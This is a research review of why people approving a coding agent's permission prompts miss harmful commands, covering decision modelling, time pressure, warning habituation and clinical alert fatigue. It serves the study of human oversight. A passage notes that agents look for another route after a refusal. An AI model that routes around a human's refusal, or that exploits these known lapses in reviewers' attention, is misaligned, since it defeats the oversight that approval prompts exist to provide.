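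By the same calculation, sensitivity (d′) equals 2(*ν*/*σ*)√*T*, so a reviewer needs four times as long to double it.

### Why haste turns into missed harm

So far the running total has started at zero, and haste has produced missed harm and false rejections in equal measure. But a reviewer who expects most proposals to be fine has reason to start closer to approval. If both kinds of error are equally bad, Bogacz and colleagues put the best starting point at (*σ*²/2*ν*) × ln(odds) towards the more likely answer. For someone who expects 73% of proposals to be acceptable, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the total should start half a unit towards approval.

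With *ν* = *σ* = 1 and a start *s* units towards approval, the miss rate is

(e^(2*s*) − e^(−2*A*)) / (e^(2*A*) − e^(−2*A*))

Replacing *s* with −*s* gives the false rejection rate. For a start half a unit towards approval, the results are:

| Boundary *A* | Harmful proposals approved | Acceptable proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 35.6% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% |

The lean towards approval raises the patient reviewer's miss rate from 1.8% to 4.9% and the hurried reviewer's from 11.9% to 35.6%. In the last row, the total starts on the approval boundary, so the reviewer approves the plan before reading anything.

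Leaning toward approval also saves time. At a boundary of 1, the reviewer handles an acceptable proposal in 0.44 time units on average instead of 0.76, and nearly all of a coding agent's proposals are acceptable. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers often use the starting point to represent a tendency to repeat past actions, so a long run of approvals might also move it toward approval.

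Harm is usually much rarer than 27%. If 1% of plans are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best starting point is 2.3 units towards approval. That is past even the patient reviewer's boundary, so the formula implies approving everything unread. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false rejection, the best starting point moves back to about 0.34 units towards approval. A reviewer under time pressure therefore needs to keep in mind how bad a miss would be, because the rarity of harm alone favours approval.

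### Where the model fits poorly

Psychologists developed the model for single judgments that people typically make in about a second, such as which way a cloud of dots is moving. Checking a plan involves many judgments about different parts, and the evidence doesn't arrive at a steady rate. A hurried reader often reads some parts properly and skips others.

This matters most when the harm is in a skipped part. If the developer reads only `build/` and `tmp/`, the evidence is accurate but favors approval. The drift then has the wrong sign, so gathering more of the same evidence makes a wrong approval more likely. With a drift of −1 and a neutral start, the developer approves the harmful command 73% of the time at a boundary of 0.5 and 98% of the time at a boundary of 2. A missing backup step has a similar effect, because the steps that are present may all look sensible.

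The basic model also treats all proposals as equally hard. Bogacz and colleagues describe an extended version in which the drift varies between decisions. Errors then take longer than correct answers because they tend to occur when the evidence is weak. If the starting point varies instead, errors are faster than correct answers because they tend to occur when the total starts near the wrong boundary. A slow approval may therefore mean that the reviewer was careful or that the prompt was uninformative, so response times alone wouldn't show which reviewers are paying attention.

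The numbers in the tables are therefore not forecasts for any real developer. The model is more useful for separating three factors: how much evidence a person requires, how much the person leans toward one answer at the start, and how good the evidence is. Experiments on AI advice have varied the time available and the stakes, which should mainly affect how much evidence a person requires.

### Hurried people and AI advice

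*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant earlier experiment. Participants played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens by following written rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Under time pressure, the screen showed a countdown for the session and a 60-second timer for each patient. The patient timer turned red at zero, but participants could still answer.

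In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with or without the timers. A correct answer scored 1 and an inferior medicine scored 0.5. Bad advice here includes both inferior and wrong recommendations.

| AI advice | Seconds per patient, untimed → timed | Accuracy, untimed → timed | Bad advice followed, untimed → timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |
| Shown with the question | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
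| Shown after a first answer | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |

When the advice came with the question, people under time pressure followed bad advice much more often, but their accuracy fell by only three points because the AI's advice was usually good. People reviewing a coding agent's work also see its proposal before forming their own view, and the agent's high success rate could hide the same weakness in catching mistakes. Usually good advice is useful protection when all errors are about equally serious, as they were in the game, but not when a few errors are very harmful.

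The first experiment, with 159 people, found a smaller rise in following bad advice, from 51% to 56%, which could have been chance. Each person alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks, and those who had worked under the timer stayed fast after it disappeared, which probably hid some of the effect. A developer who learns to answer prompts quickly before a deadline might likewise keep doing so afterwards.

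In another earlier study, hurried people became worse at both accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was correct on about half of the reviews they saw. In one condition, people earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds on average, compared with about 30 without the limit, so they rushed even though they had time left.

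Under the time limit, participants who saw an AI-written explanation were less likely to correct a wrong first answer when the advice was right, and less likely to keep a right first answer when the advice was wrong. One participant wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it". Overall accuracy fell only slightly, but people do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so it had little room to fall.

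Experts also lean on AI more when they have less time. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology professionals estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown and blurred before it ended. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, reliance averaged 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it. The rise is about half a standard deviation of the individual changes, a moderate effect in a small sample. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists' time pressure normally comes from a pile of specimens rather than a countdown on each.

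Greater reliance doesn't necessarily mean more harmful errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same experiment and counted the cases in which an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. These made up about 7% of the 560 assisted estimates. They were no more frequent under time pressure, but the answers were further from the truth. That difference is based on roughly 40 cases, and because the data are the same, the reanalysis doesn't independently confirm the 2024 result.

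Other research is mixed, and some of it found that people relied less on automation when time was short. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which people first answered alone and then decided whether to switch to the AI's answer. Cutting the time for that second decision usually reduced their reliance on the AI. Hurried people probably take whichever answer needs the least further work, which is their own if they already have one and the AI's recommendation if they don't. The easiest answer to a permission prompt is yes, so time pressure probably increases approvals.

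There is little direct evidence about programming. *Offloading Score* (2026) describes an experiment in which 40 people built web applications with any AI tools they liked, half with one hour and half with four. The experiment was meant to validate a new measure of reliance on AI by checking whether it was higher in the one-hour group. This assumes that time pressure increases reliance, so the experiment can't also test that assumption. The measure also doesn't show how long people spent reading the code. A better test of whether time pressure causes errors would give reviewers different amounts of time to check the same AI-written changes, some containing faults, and count the faults they missed.

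### Why more time doesn't always help

In the model, slowing people down prevents errors only while reading still produces useful evidence. The extreme case is a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which shows none of the file's contents. The drift is zero, so the error rate is 50% however high the boundary is. A reviewer with a boundary of 2 would take four units of time on average, twice as long as with an informative prompt, and still be guessing. Bogacz and colleagues point out that with no information, the best strategy is to guess immediately. A developer has better choices, such as opening the file or refusing to run it.

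Higher stakes can also lengthen a decision without improving it. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, people who would lose 80 cents for each wrong answer spent 40% longer on their first judgment, but their accuracy barely changed. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked 52 people to diagnose a made-up bone disease in virtual creatures, with an AI that was right about 28 of 40 images. One group could lose a £4.50 bonus for low accuracy and read that the disease was life-threatening. The other group could lose £1.50, had an easier accuracy target and read that the disease was mild.

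The high-stakes group took longer with the AI's help (a difference of 0.44 standard deviations) but was no more accurate. It also made more errors on the images where the AI was wrong (*r* = 0.27, a small to medium effect).

Johnson's analysis of individual decisions suggests that the extra time was wasted. When participants in the low-stakes group had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, each standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds that they kept their answer. In the high-stakes group, extra time gave almost no such advantage. Johnson suggests that the images may have been too hard for people to check their own judgment, so they deferred to the AI under pressure. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that frightening prompts make people answer more carefully.

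People may also be reluctant to admit that they can't tell. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this reluctance grows when AI advice is available, even when the advice is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy. When a prompt contains no useful information, "I don't know" is often the right response.

How people start a task may determine what they gain from extra time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether a city should accept a company's offer to deal with polluted water. Their evidence was seven documents of varying reliability. Some had a chatbot from the start, some only for the last third of the time, and some not at all.

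With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who started alone. With 30 minutes, they tended to write worse ones. The extra time greatly improved the essays of people who started alone and helped them remember the documents. It improved the other group's essays only modestly and did not help their memory of the documents. Having the chatbot early seems to have replaced some of the reading that would have made the extra time useful. Writing an essay is very different from approving a command, but a developer who reads the agent's plan before thinking about the task may gain less from a longer review for the same reason.

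Better evidence can help more than extra time. In the model, doubling the drift while keeping the boundary at 1 cuts errors from 11.9% to 1.8%. Doubling the boundary instead gives the same error rate but takes four times as long (1.93 units instead of 0.48). Hossain and colleagues' results with approval screens fit this pattern. People who read a single statement of the consequence caught at least as many harmful requests as those who read the full log, in slightly less time. For `../shared/`, ten seconds spent checking which projects use the folder could settle the question, where ten more seconds looking at the command might add nothing.

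## Habituation to security warnings and consent dialogs

A developer with no deadline may still approve the fortieth prompt without reading it, because it looks like the previous thirty-nine. People have clicked through the same few messages from browsers, phones and websites for many years, and researchers have measured how their responses change with repetition.

### How to tell habituation from other causes

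In habituation, the response to a stimulus weakens with repetition and partly recovers after a break. The decline can also spread to new stimuli that look similar, which psychologists call generalisation.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard explanation of habituation. When someone first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it. At later sightings, the brain unconsciously compares the new image with the model and responds less if the two match. The person then looks at the warning less and relies on memory. During a break the model fades, so the warning seems slightly new again.

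None of this depends on whether the warnings are right, and people can habituate to a warning that is accurate every time. By contrast, someone who has concluded that warnings are usually false, as clinicians often do about drug alerts, has made an inference that may well be correct. A habit is a learned action that a cue sets off, such as pressing Enter when a box appears, and the finger can move before the person notices that this box is different. Tiredness dulls the response to everything, new or familiar. These causes often act together, but a new design or a day off should affect them differently:

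| Cause | Same message in a new design | A day without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Attention returns | Attention partly returns |
| Habit of pressing yes | Helps if it disrupts the usual key press | Little change |
| Belief that warnings are usually false | Little change | Little change |
| Tiredness | Little change | Attention returns |

### Five days of warnings in a brain scanner

Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people, aged 19 to 29, once a day for five days while tracking their eye movements. Each session contained 260 images, shown for three seconds each. Forty security warnings appeared four times a day. Twenty of them always looked the same, and the other twenty looked different each time, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The other 100 images were ordinary software screens, 20 of them new that day. Participants rated how serious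 each warning was. The new screens helped the researchers separate habituation from tiredness, which would have weakened the response to new and old images alike.

When a warning was repeated within a session, activity fell in the brain areas that process images. Activity fell less in several brain regions when the warnings changed. People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on an image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth.

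Attention partly recovered overnight. People's eyes stopped at 0.37 more points on a warning's first showing than on its last showing the day before. This recovery was small compared with the total drop, and by the fifth day the researchers could no longer detect any recovery in the brain scans. Attention to the changing warnings recovered no better overnight than attention to the fixed ones, so the changing warnings' advantage came from a slower decline.

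The study had only fifteen participants, and they did not have to make a decision about any warning. Someone who only glances at a familiar warning may have recognised it and still choose the safe option, so the researchers needed a second experiment to find out whether less looking leads to worse decisions.

### Three weeks of app permissions

For that experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told students it belonged to somebody else. On each of 15 weekdays, the students had to install three of ten apps on their own phones and rank them. Before each installation, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm. Four were risky: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time and selling browsing data. The researchers told the students to refuse any app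 that requested one of these four. The students passed a quiz on the list before starting, and they risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part for long enough to be counted. Of these, 55 always saw the same permission screen design, and the other 47 saw one that changed each time, drawn from 16 variations. Together they saw 7,248 permission screens, an average of 4.7 per person per weekday, and 2,695 of those included a risky permission.

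| Group | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed design | 87% | 55% |
| Changing design | 87% | 76% |
| Everyone | 87% | 64% |

In the fixed group, each further screen cut the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7%. Over the roughly 71 screens a student saw in three weeks, this compounded to a fall of about 86%, from odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of refusing to little better than even. In the changing group, each screen cut the odds by about 1.2%.

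Students' odds of refusing a risky screen were about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more. The evidence for this recovery is weaker than the evidence for the decline, because the researchers used a one-sided test and a two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Both groups refused risky apps 87% of the time at first, but refusals fell by 32 points in the group that saw a fixed warning design and by 11 points in the group whose design changed. Seeing the same design repeatedly probably caused the 21-point gap. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that students may have learned the warnings were empty, because nothing bad happened to those who installed a risky app, but both groups could have learned this. The changing design didn't simply look more alarming either, since both groups started at the same refusal rate. The 11-point fall could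 have several causes, including a belief that the warnings were empty, boredom with the study, and habituation that the changing design failed to prevent.

The task was also easier than approving commands. Students only had to spot one of four phrases they had memorised, and more than a third of the screens contained one. A student who installed an app that wanted to "delete your photos" had almost certainly not read the screen, or had read it and stopped caring. The analysis covers only risky apps, so it doesn't show whether students also became less likely to refuse harmless ones. But the decline began at fewer than five screens a day, and a coding agent can produce that many prompts in a few minutes.

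### How habituation spreads to similar prompts

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested whether routine notifications make people careless about a security warning they have never seen. They paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons, with ten seconds for each. After each picture, a small notification showed participants their score, and they had to click "continue". Once, a security warning that appeared to come from the website hosting the picture replaced the notification. Half the participants saw the warning after their first picture, before any notifications, and the other half saw it after their fifteenth, having dismissed 14 notifications.

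Each person saw one of four warnings or, as a check for tiredness, a picture of a yellow duck. The shares below are calculated from the odds that the researchers report, and each is based on about 60 people.

| Warning | Resemblance to the score notification | Clicked through, after 1st picture | Clicked through, after 15th picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
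| Install a browser extension | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | Slight | 13% | 8% |

Seeing fourteen harmless notifications nearly doubled the share of people who agreed to a similar-looking location request. The increase for the extension warning is less certain, since it too was significant only in a one-sided test. People moved the mouse no faster to dismiss the duck after the fifteenth picture than after the first, which is evidence against tiredness as the explanation. They may still have learned where to click, which would help most with warnings that shared the notification's layout.

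The difference between similar and dissimilar warnings was also less clear in response times than in choices. Vance and colleagues class the save-file warning as unaffected, but they estimate that people answered it about half a second faster after the fifteenth picture, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Response times to the score notification levelled off after about four showings.

Habituation can also keep people from noticing a change in a familiar dialog. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013, summarised in Vance et al., 2018) showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed at once. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by two-thirds. An unexpected `../shared/` at the end of a familiar `rm -rf build/ tmp/` command is the same kind of change.

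### When people heed warnings

Repeated exposure doesn't make people ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25.4 million full-page warnings that users of Chrome and Firefox met in the middle of 2013. These are the shares of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7% | 23% |
| Phishing | 9% | 18% |
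| SSL (connection not verified) | 33% | 70% |

People stopped at most malware and phishing warnings, although earlier laboratory studies had led many security experts to expect otherwise. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through.

The accuracy of the warnings explains much of the difference between the rows. Browsers show malware and phishing warnings for sites on a Google list that is almost always right. An SSL warning means the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the real site. An attack can cause this, but so can a badly configured server, and an earlier study found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered false warnings. People who click through SSL warnings may therefore have sensibly concluded that many are false, rather than stopped noticing them.

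The timing of the clicks suggests that repetition mattered as well. In Chrome, the most common SSL error made up 56% of the warnings. People clicked through it 82% of the time, and about half of these clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates, a rarer error, had a click-through rate of 57%, and half of the clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of fatigue. But the most common error also tends to appear on every visit to the same site, so some of the quick clicks must have come from people who knew what they would find.

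Technical skill didn't make people more careful. Firefox users on Linux, who Akhawe and Felt assumed were more technical on average, clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Similar overconfidence may be common among people who use coding agents.

Google then redesigned Chrome's SSL warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tested versions on randomly chosen users of pre-release Chrome. With the old warning, 31% turned back. Simpler wording in the old layout raised this to 32%, and the same wording in a new layout raised it to 58%. The new layout had a bright blue button for going back to safety and put the option to proceed behind a link labelled "Advanced". After Google released the redesign in August 2014, the share of all Chrome users who turned back rose from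 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% around the new year.

The gain didn't come from better understanding. Asked to choose between two possible consequences of ignoring the warning, 49% of people who had read the new text chose correctly, no better than guessing. Novelty probably explains little of the gain, because the gain lasted for months. But most users saw at most one such warning a month, too few to test how well the new layout would work if they saw forty a day.

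A third Google study, *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016), varied how long Chrome remembered a user's decision to proceed past a warning. Chrome had previously forgotten the decision when the browser restarted, so people who relied on a misconfigured site saw the same warning repeatedly. The study randomly assigned users to one of six storage periods and counted 1.6 million warnings. People heeded 56% of warnings under the old rule, 70% when Chrome remembered for a week and 75% when it remembered for three months. Chrome adopted the one-week rule in September 2015.

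Weinberger and Felt credit the gain to fewer false alarms, but part of it probably comes from how warnings are counted. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite its warning. That person clicks through nine of ten warnings if the browser warns on every visit, but only one of two if it remembers the first decision.

Another measure in the study avoids some of this problem. Weinberger and Felt looked at people who had clicked through a warning and then saw the same warning again after the exception expired. Under the old rule, 16% of them turned back this time, compared with 21% after a week and 26% after three months. People may have recovered from habituation, or the site may have mattered less to them three months later.

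All these browser figures date from 2013 to 2016. Browser warnings and web security have changed since then, so the figures don't measure how today's users behave.

### Consent dialogs

The effect of layout is easier to see in consent dialogs, because many people have no strong view about the question. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to Accept?*, tested versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. Polite wording and button labels that stressed a free choice lowered consent. They suggested that years of licence agreements had taught people to accept such boxes, and that this response "seems to spill over" to questions about privacy and safety. This explanation is plausible, but their data don't test it because they didn't control what people had seen before.

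Cookie banners, which ask visitors to accept tracking, have since become the most common consent dialogs. For *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues varied the cookie notices on a German website. They found that more people accepted tracking when they had only a yes-or-no choice than when they had to allow each category separately.

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, measured this on the open web. They had 563 Americans install a browser extension that replaced sites' own cookie banners with one of six designs, chosen at random for each site, and passed the person's choice on to the site wherever it could. Participants visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week. The table shows their choices in ordinary browsing, adding the estimated effect of each design to the results for a neutral banner:

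| Banner design | Accepted all | Rejected all | Closed the banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options visible | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Accept all" moved to the top | 65% | 14% | 18% |
| "Reject all" behind an extra click | 66% | 5% | 24% |
| "Accept all" behind an extra click | 18% | 23% | 52% |

On cookie banners, placing any option behind one more click cut its use by about two thirds, while moving the buttons around changed little. Going into the settings menu added about four seconds, roughly 1.5 times as long as people usually spent on a banner, and that was enough to deter most of them. Few people feel strongly about cookies, but someone determined to reach a site will click twice to pass a browser warning. In 2013, people passed Chrome's malware warning more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's took one.

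Closing the banner leaves the decision to the site's default, which in the United States is usually acceptance. Only 22% of participants knew this, and 52% believed that closing meant rejecting. When the "accept all" button was missing, half of all decisions were left to a default that most people misunderstood.

Farronato and colleagues also tested repetition directly and found no fatigue. They randomly assigned people to see at most one banner every ten minutes or one an hour. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%, but their rates of accepting everything differed by only 0.9 percentage points. With this sample, the study could have missed a true difference of up to about eight points, and the researchers concede that the contrast in exposure may have been too small.

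Over the week, for every ten further sites a person visited, closing the banner became 2.3 percentage points more common and accepting all cookies became 2 points less common. Farronato and colleagues think this was probably because participants were losing interest in the study. If repetition played a part, it pushed people towards closing the banner, the quickest way out, rather than accepting cookies.

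The researchers estimate that banners on every site would cost each user about $4 of time a week, and that one browser-wide choice would leave people about $3.70 a week better off than the best banner. This argument for asking once works because a wrong answer about cookies does little harm, so it doesn't apply to a stored permission to delete files.

### From warnings to permission prompts

Permission prompts share the features that produced the steepest declines. Claude Code's prompts for shell commands use the same heading, closing question and answers, so usually only the description and the command differ, and the user can approve with one key press. The Batman experiment suggests that someone who has approved `npm test` thirty times will pay as little attention to the first `rm -rf`, since those two prompts look more alike than a score notification and a location request do. The fall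 in refusals over long sessions in Anthropic's test fits this account, though tiredness or a growing belief that prompts are harmless would produce the same fall.

Refusing a permission prompt also takes more work than approving it, even though the option to refuse is visible, unlike in many cookie banners. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents look for another route after a refusal, so refusing can lead to another, similar prompt. Anyone who wants the prompts to stop therefore has a reason to approve, even when paying full attention.

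Chrome's most successful remedy, a layout that steered users towards turning back, would probably do harm in a coding agent's approval prompts. Google could use it because turning back was nearly always safe and users lost little by it. Nearly all of a coding agent's requests are acceptable, so a layout that steered people towards refusal would mainly produce false rejections, and users would soon switch it off.

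Changing the appearance of prompts is more promising, but it only gets people to look. In the app store, a student who looked could read "sell your web-browsing data" and know how to respond. Zhong and colleagues point out that agents' prompts show commands but not what the commands will do to the user's files. Animating a prompt doesn't make `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` easier to judge. A distinctive design might work better if it appeared only with risky actions, such as deletions outside the project, because it would stay rare and look different from routine prompts. But it would also teach people that prompts without it are safe, making any risky command the software failed to flag even easier to miss.

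The timescale also differs. The warnings in these studies ranged from about one a month in Chrome to 160 in 15 minutes in the brain scanner, and none of the studies measured recovery after a break shorter than a night. It isn't clear whether a lunch break would restore any attention to prompts, or how many days of heavy use would eliminate the overnight recovery.

The closest evidence from work with AI agents comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by agents. From their earliest reviews to their latest, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. The typical size of the agents' pull requests stayed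 flat, which the paper takes as a sign that the work hadn't become easier to review.

However, size is a crude measure of difficulty, and the analysis doesn't show whether the later approvals let more faults through. No one changed how the pull requests looked or gave reviewers a break, the two tests that could separate habituation from the alternatives. For example, a reviewer who had correctly learned that a particular agent writes good code would also approve more and comment less.

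## Why clinicians override medical alerts

A reviewer who approves more and more of an agent's work may have stopped checking it, or may have learned that the work is good. Hospitals have faced the same ambiguity for over twenty years, because doctors dismiss most of the software warnings that interrupt them when they order drugs. An alert override is a clinician's decision to proceed despite a computer alert, whether or not that decision was right. It resembles approving a permission prompt, except that the doctor wrote the order, whereas the developer didn't write the command, and the software shows an alert only when it suspects a problem.

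### How a prescribing alert arises

When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's recorded allergies, other medicines and sometimes kidney tests. If a rule matches, an alert holds up the order until the doctor cancels the order or overrides the alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the allergy rules at a large teaching hospital in Alabama. An alert appears there if the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug itself, another drug in its class or a drug in the same wider group. An order for the diuretic furosemide can therefore set off a warning about an allergy to the antibiotic Bactrim.

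In 2023 the hospital's prescribers received 101,492 allergy alerts about 9,111 patients, or 11 per patient. The drug matched the recorded allergy exactly in only 9.7% of the alerts. In 70%, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Many of the records also described something other than an allergy. Nausea and vomiting, which are usually side effects, made up 31% of the ten most common reactions in the overridden alerts.

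Such errors are hard to remove. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of patients whose skin tests were negative for penicillin allergy. Of the 55 who returned to the medical centre within a year, 20 had the allergy entered again without good reason. Other alerts are accurate but reach the wrong person or come too early. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to verify a patient's home medicines that appears when a physician opens the task before the pharmacist has finished.

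Designers tolerate false alarms to avoid missing real problems. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, nearly all safety-related workplaces set their alarm thresholds very low for this reason, and most of the alarms turn out to be false.

### How often clinicians override

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found override rates of 49% to 96% in 17 papers. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, in 23 studies. For drug interaction alerts alone, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) gives an average of 90%, and *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction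 Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) gives 80%. These averages combine very different systems, so they are a poor guide to the rate at any one hospital, but they show no sign that the problem is going away.

The Alabama prescribers overrode 98.9% of their allergy alerts. The rate was almost the same for potentially life-threatening reactions (98.5%) as for the rest (98.9%), and an exact match with the recorded allergy made almost no difference either. Nearly all the alerts may have been useless, in which case the prescribers were right to override them, or the prescribers may have stopped telling the alerts apart. Masud and colleagues consider both explanations. Physicians told the researchers that they often knew an alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason to get past it.

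### Overload or desensitisation

People in medicine usually blame overrides on "alert fatigue", which could mean at least two things. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tests two explanations against each other, overload and desensitisation. Overloaded clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, and useless alerts make the sorting harder. Desensitised clinicians have become habituated to a particular alert. Overload predicts that clinicians with more work, more complicated patients and more useless alerts will accept fewer alerts, while desensitisation predicts that clinicians will often accept a new alert at first and then accept it less over time.

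The researchers tested both predictions on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The records included about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine. The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts.

Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 30% lower, in relative terms, for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference.

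These results fit overload, but ignoring reminders may also produce more reminders and more repeats, because an ignored reminder may well reappear at the next visit. If clinicians had overridden a reminder for a patient once, they overrode its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. A clinician who had a good reason the first time would do the same without any overload. Clinicians who received more *drug* alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which counts against a simple overload explanation.

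The absence of a workload effect doesn't rule out an effect of time pressure, because visits per year are a poor measure of how rushed a doctor is at a given moment, and Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described paying less attention on busy ward rounds, on after-hours shifts and late at night.

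Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance started high and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

A randomised study of a different kind of alert did find a decline. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians whose software prompted them to refer patients to a clinical trial. Over 36 weeks, the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35%, dropping by 2.7% per time period. Ancker and colleagues take each period to be a week, but 36 weekly falls of that size would have brought the rate down to 19%, so the periods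 were probably longer. According to Health Data Management's *Study*, referrals fell faster than responses did, so physicians may have kept answering the prompt after they stopped acting on it. They may also have run out of suitable patients.

The two studies can both be right. The New York clinicians were each already receiving about 4,200 reminders a year, so a new one looked like the others, and their response to it may already have weakened. A recruitment prompt was more unusual, so the response to it had more room to decline. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is correct, the lack of a consistent decline in New York is weak evidence against desensitisation.

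If overload is the cause, hospitals should send fewer alerts, starting with repeats for the same patient. If desensitisation is the cause, they should change how an alert looks or retire it after a while. The recruitment study suggested shorter alert runs for physicians in community practice and longer ones at universities. A coding agent that asks about the same harmless command five times in a session causes overload, so storing a narrow allow rule for that command would help, while redesigning the prompt would not.

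### When most alarms are false

A third explanation is the cry-wolf effect, in which people who experience many false alarms come to trust the system less, and then respond more slowly and less often. This can happen even when they are not overloaded or desensitized to alerts.

Suppose doctors place 10,000 orders, 20 of which are dangerous. The software flags 19 of the dangerous orders and 9% of the safe ones (898). Only 19 of the 917 alerts, or about 2%, are useful, so a doctor has to read 50 on average to find a useful one. The chance that 50 alerts in a row contain nothing useful is 36% (0.98⁵⁰), and a doctor would have to read 149 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one useful alert.

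If false alarms were halved to 4.5% of safe orders, clinicians would read about 25 alerts for each useful one, without losing any of the 19 useful alerts. For half of all alerts to be useful, the software could flag only 0.2% of safe orders. The rarer the danger, the lower the false alarm rate must be. If one permission prompt in a thousand is harmful, a developer has to read a thousand to find it.

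Alerts may not take long to read, but they interrupt doctors who are thinking about something else. The typical New York clinician received 966 drug alerts a year. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take under three hours and, with 2% of them useful, would turn up 19 useful ones, which seems worth the time. One doctor told Newton and colleagues about holding six pieces of information in mind when an alert appeared and losing two of them.

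Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may respond to alerts about as often as alerts are useful, so that if 2% are useful, they respond to about 2%. This response rate would look reasonable while protecting very few patients, because a doctor who responds to 2% of alerts without reading them acts on only about 2% of the useful ones.

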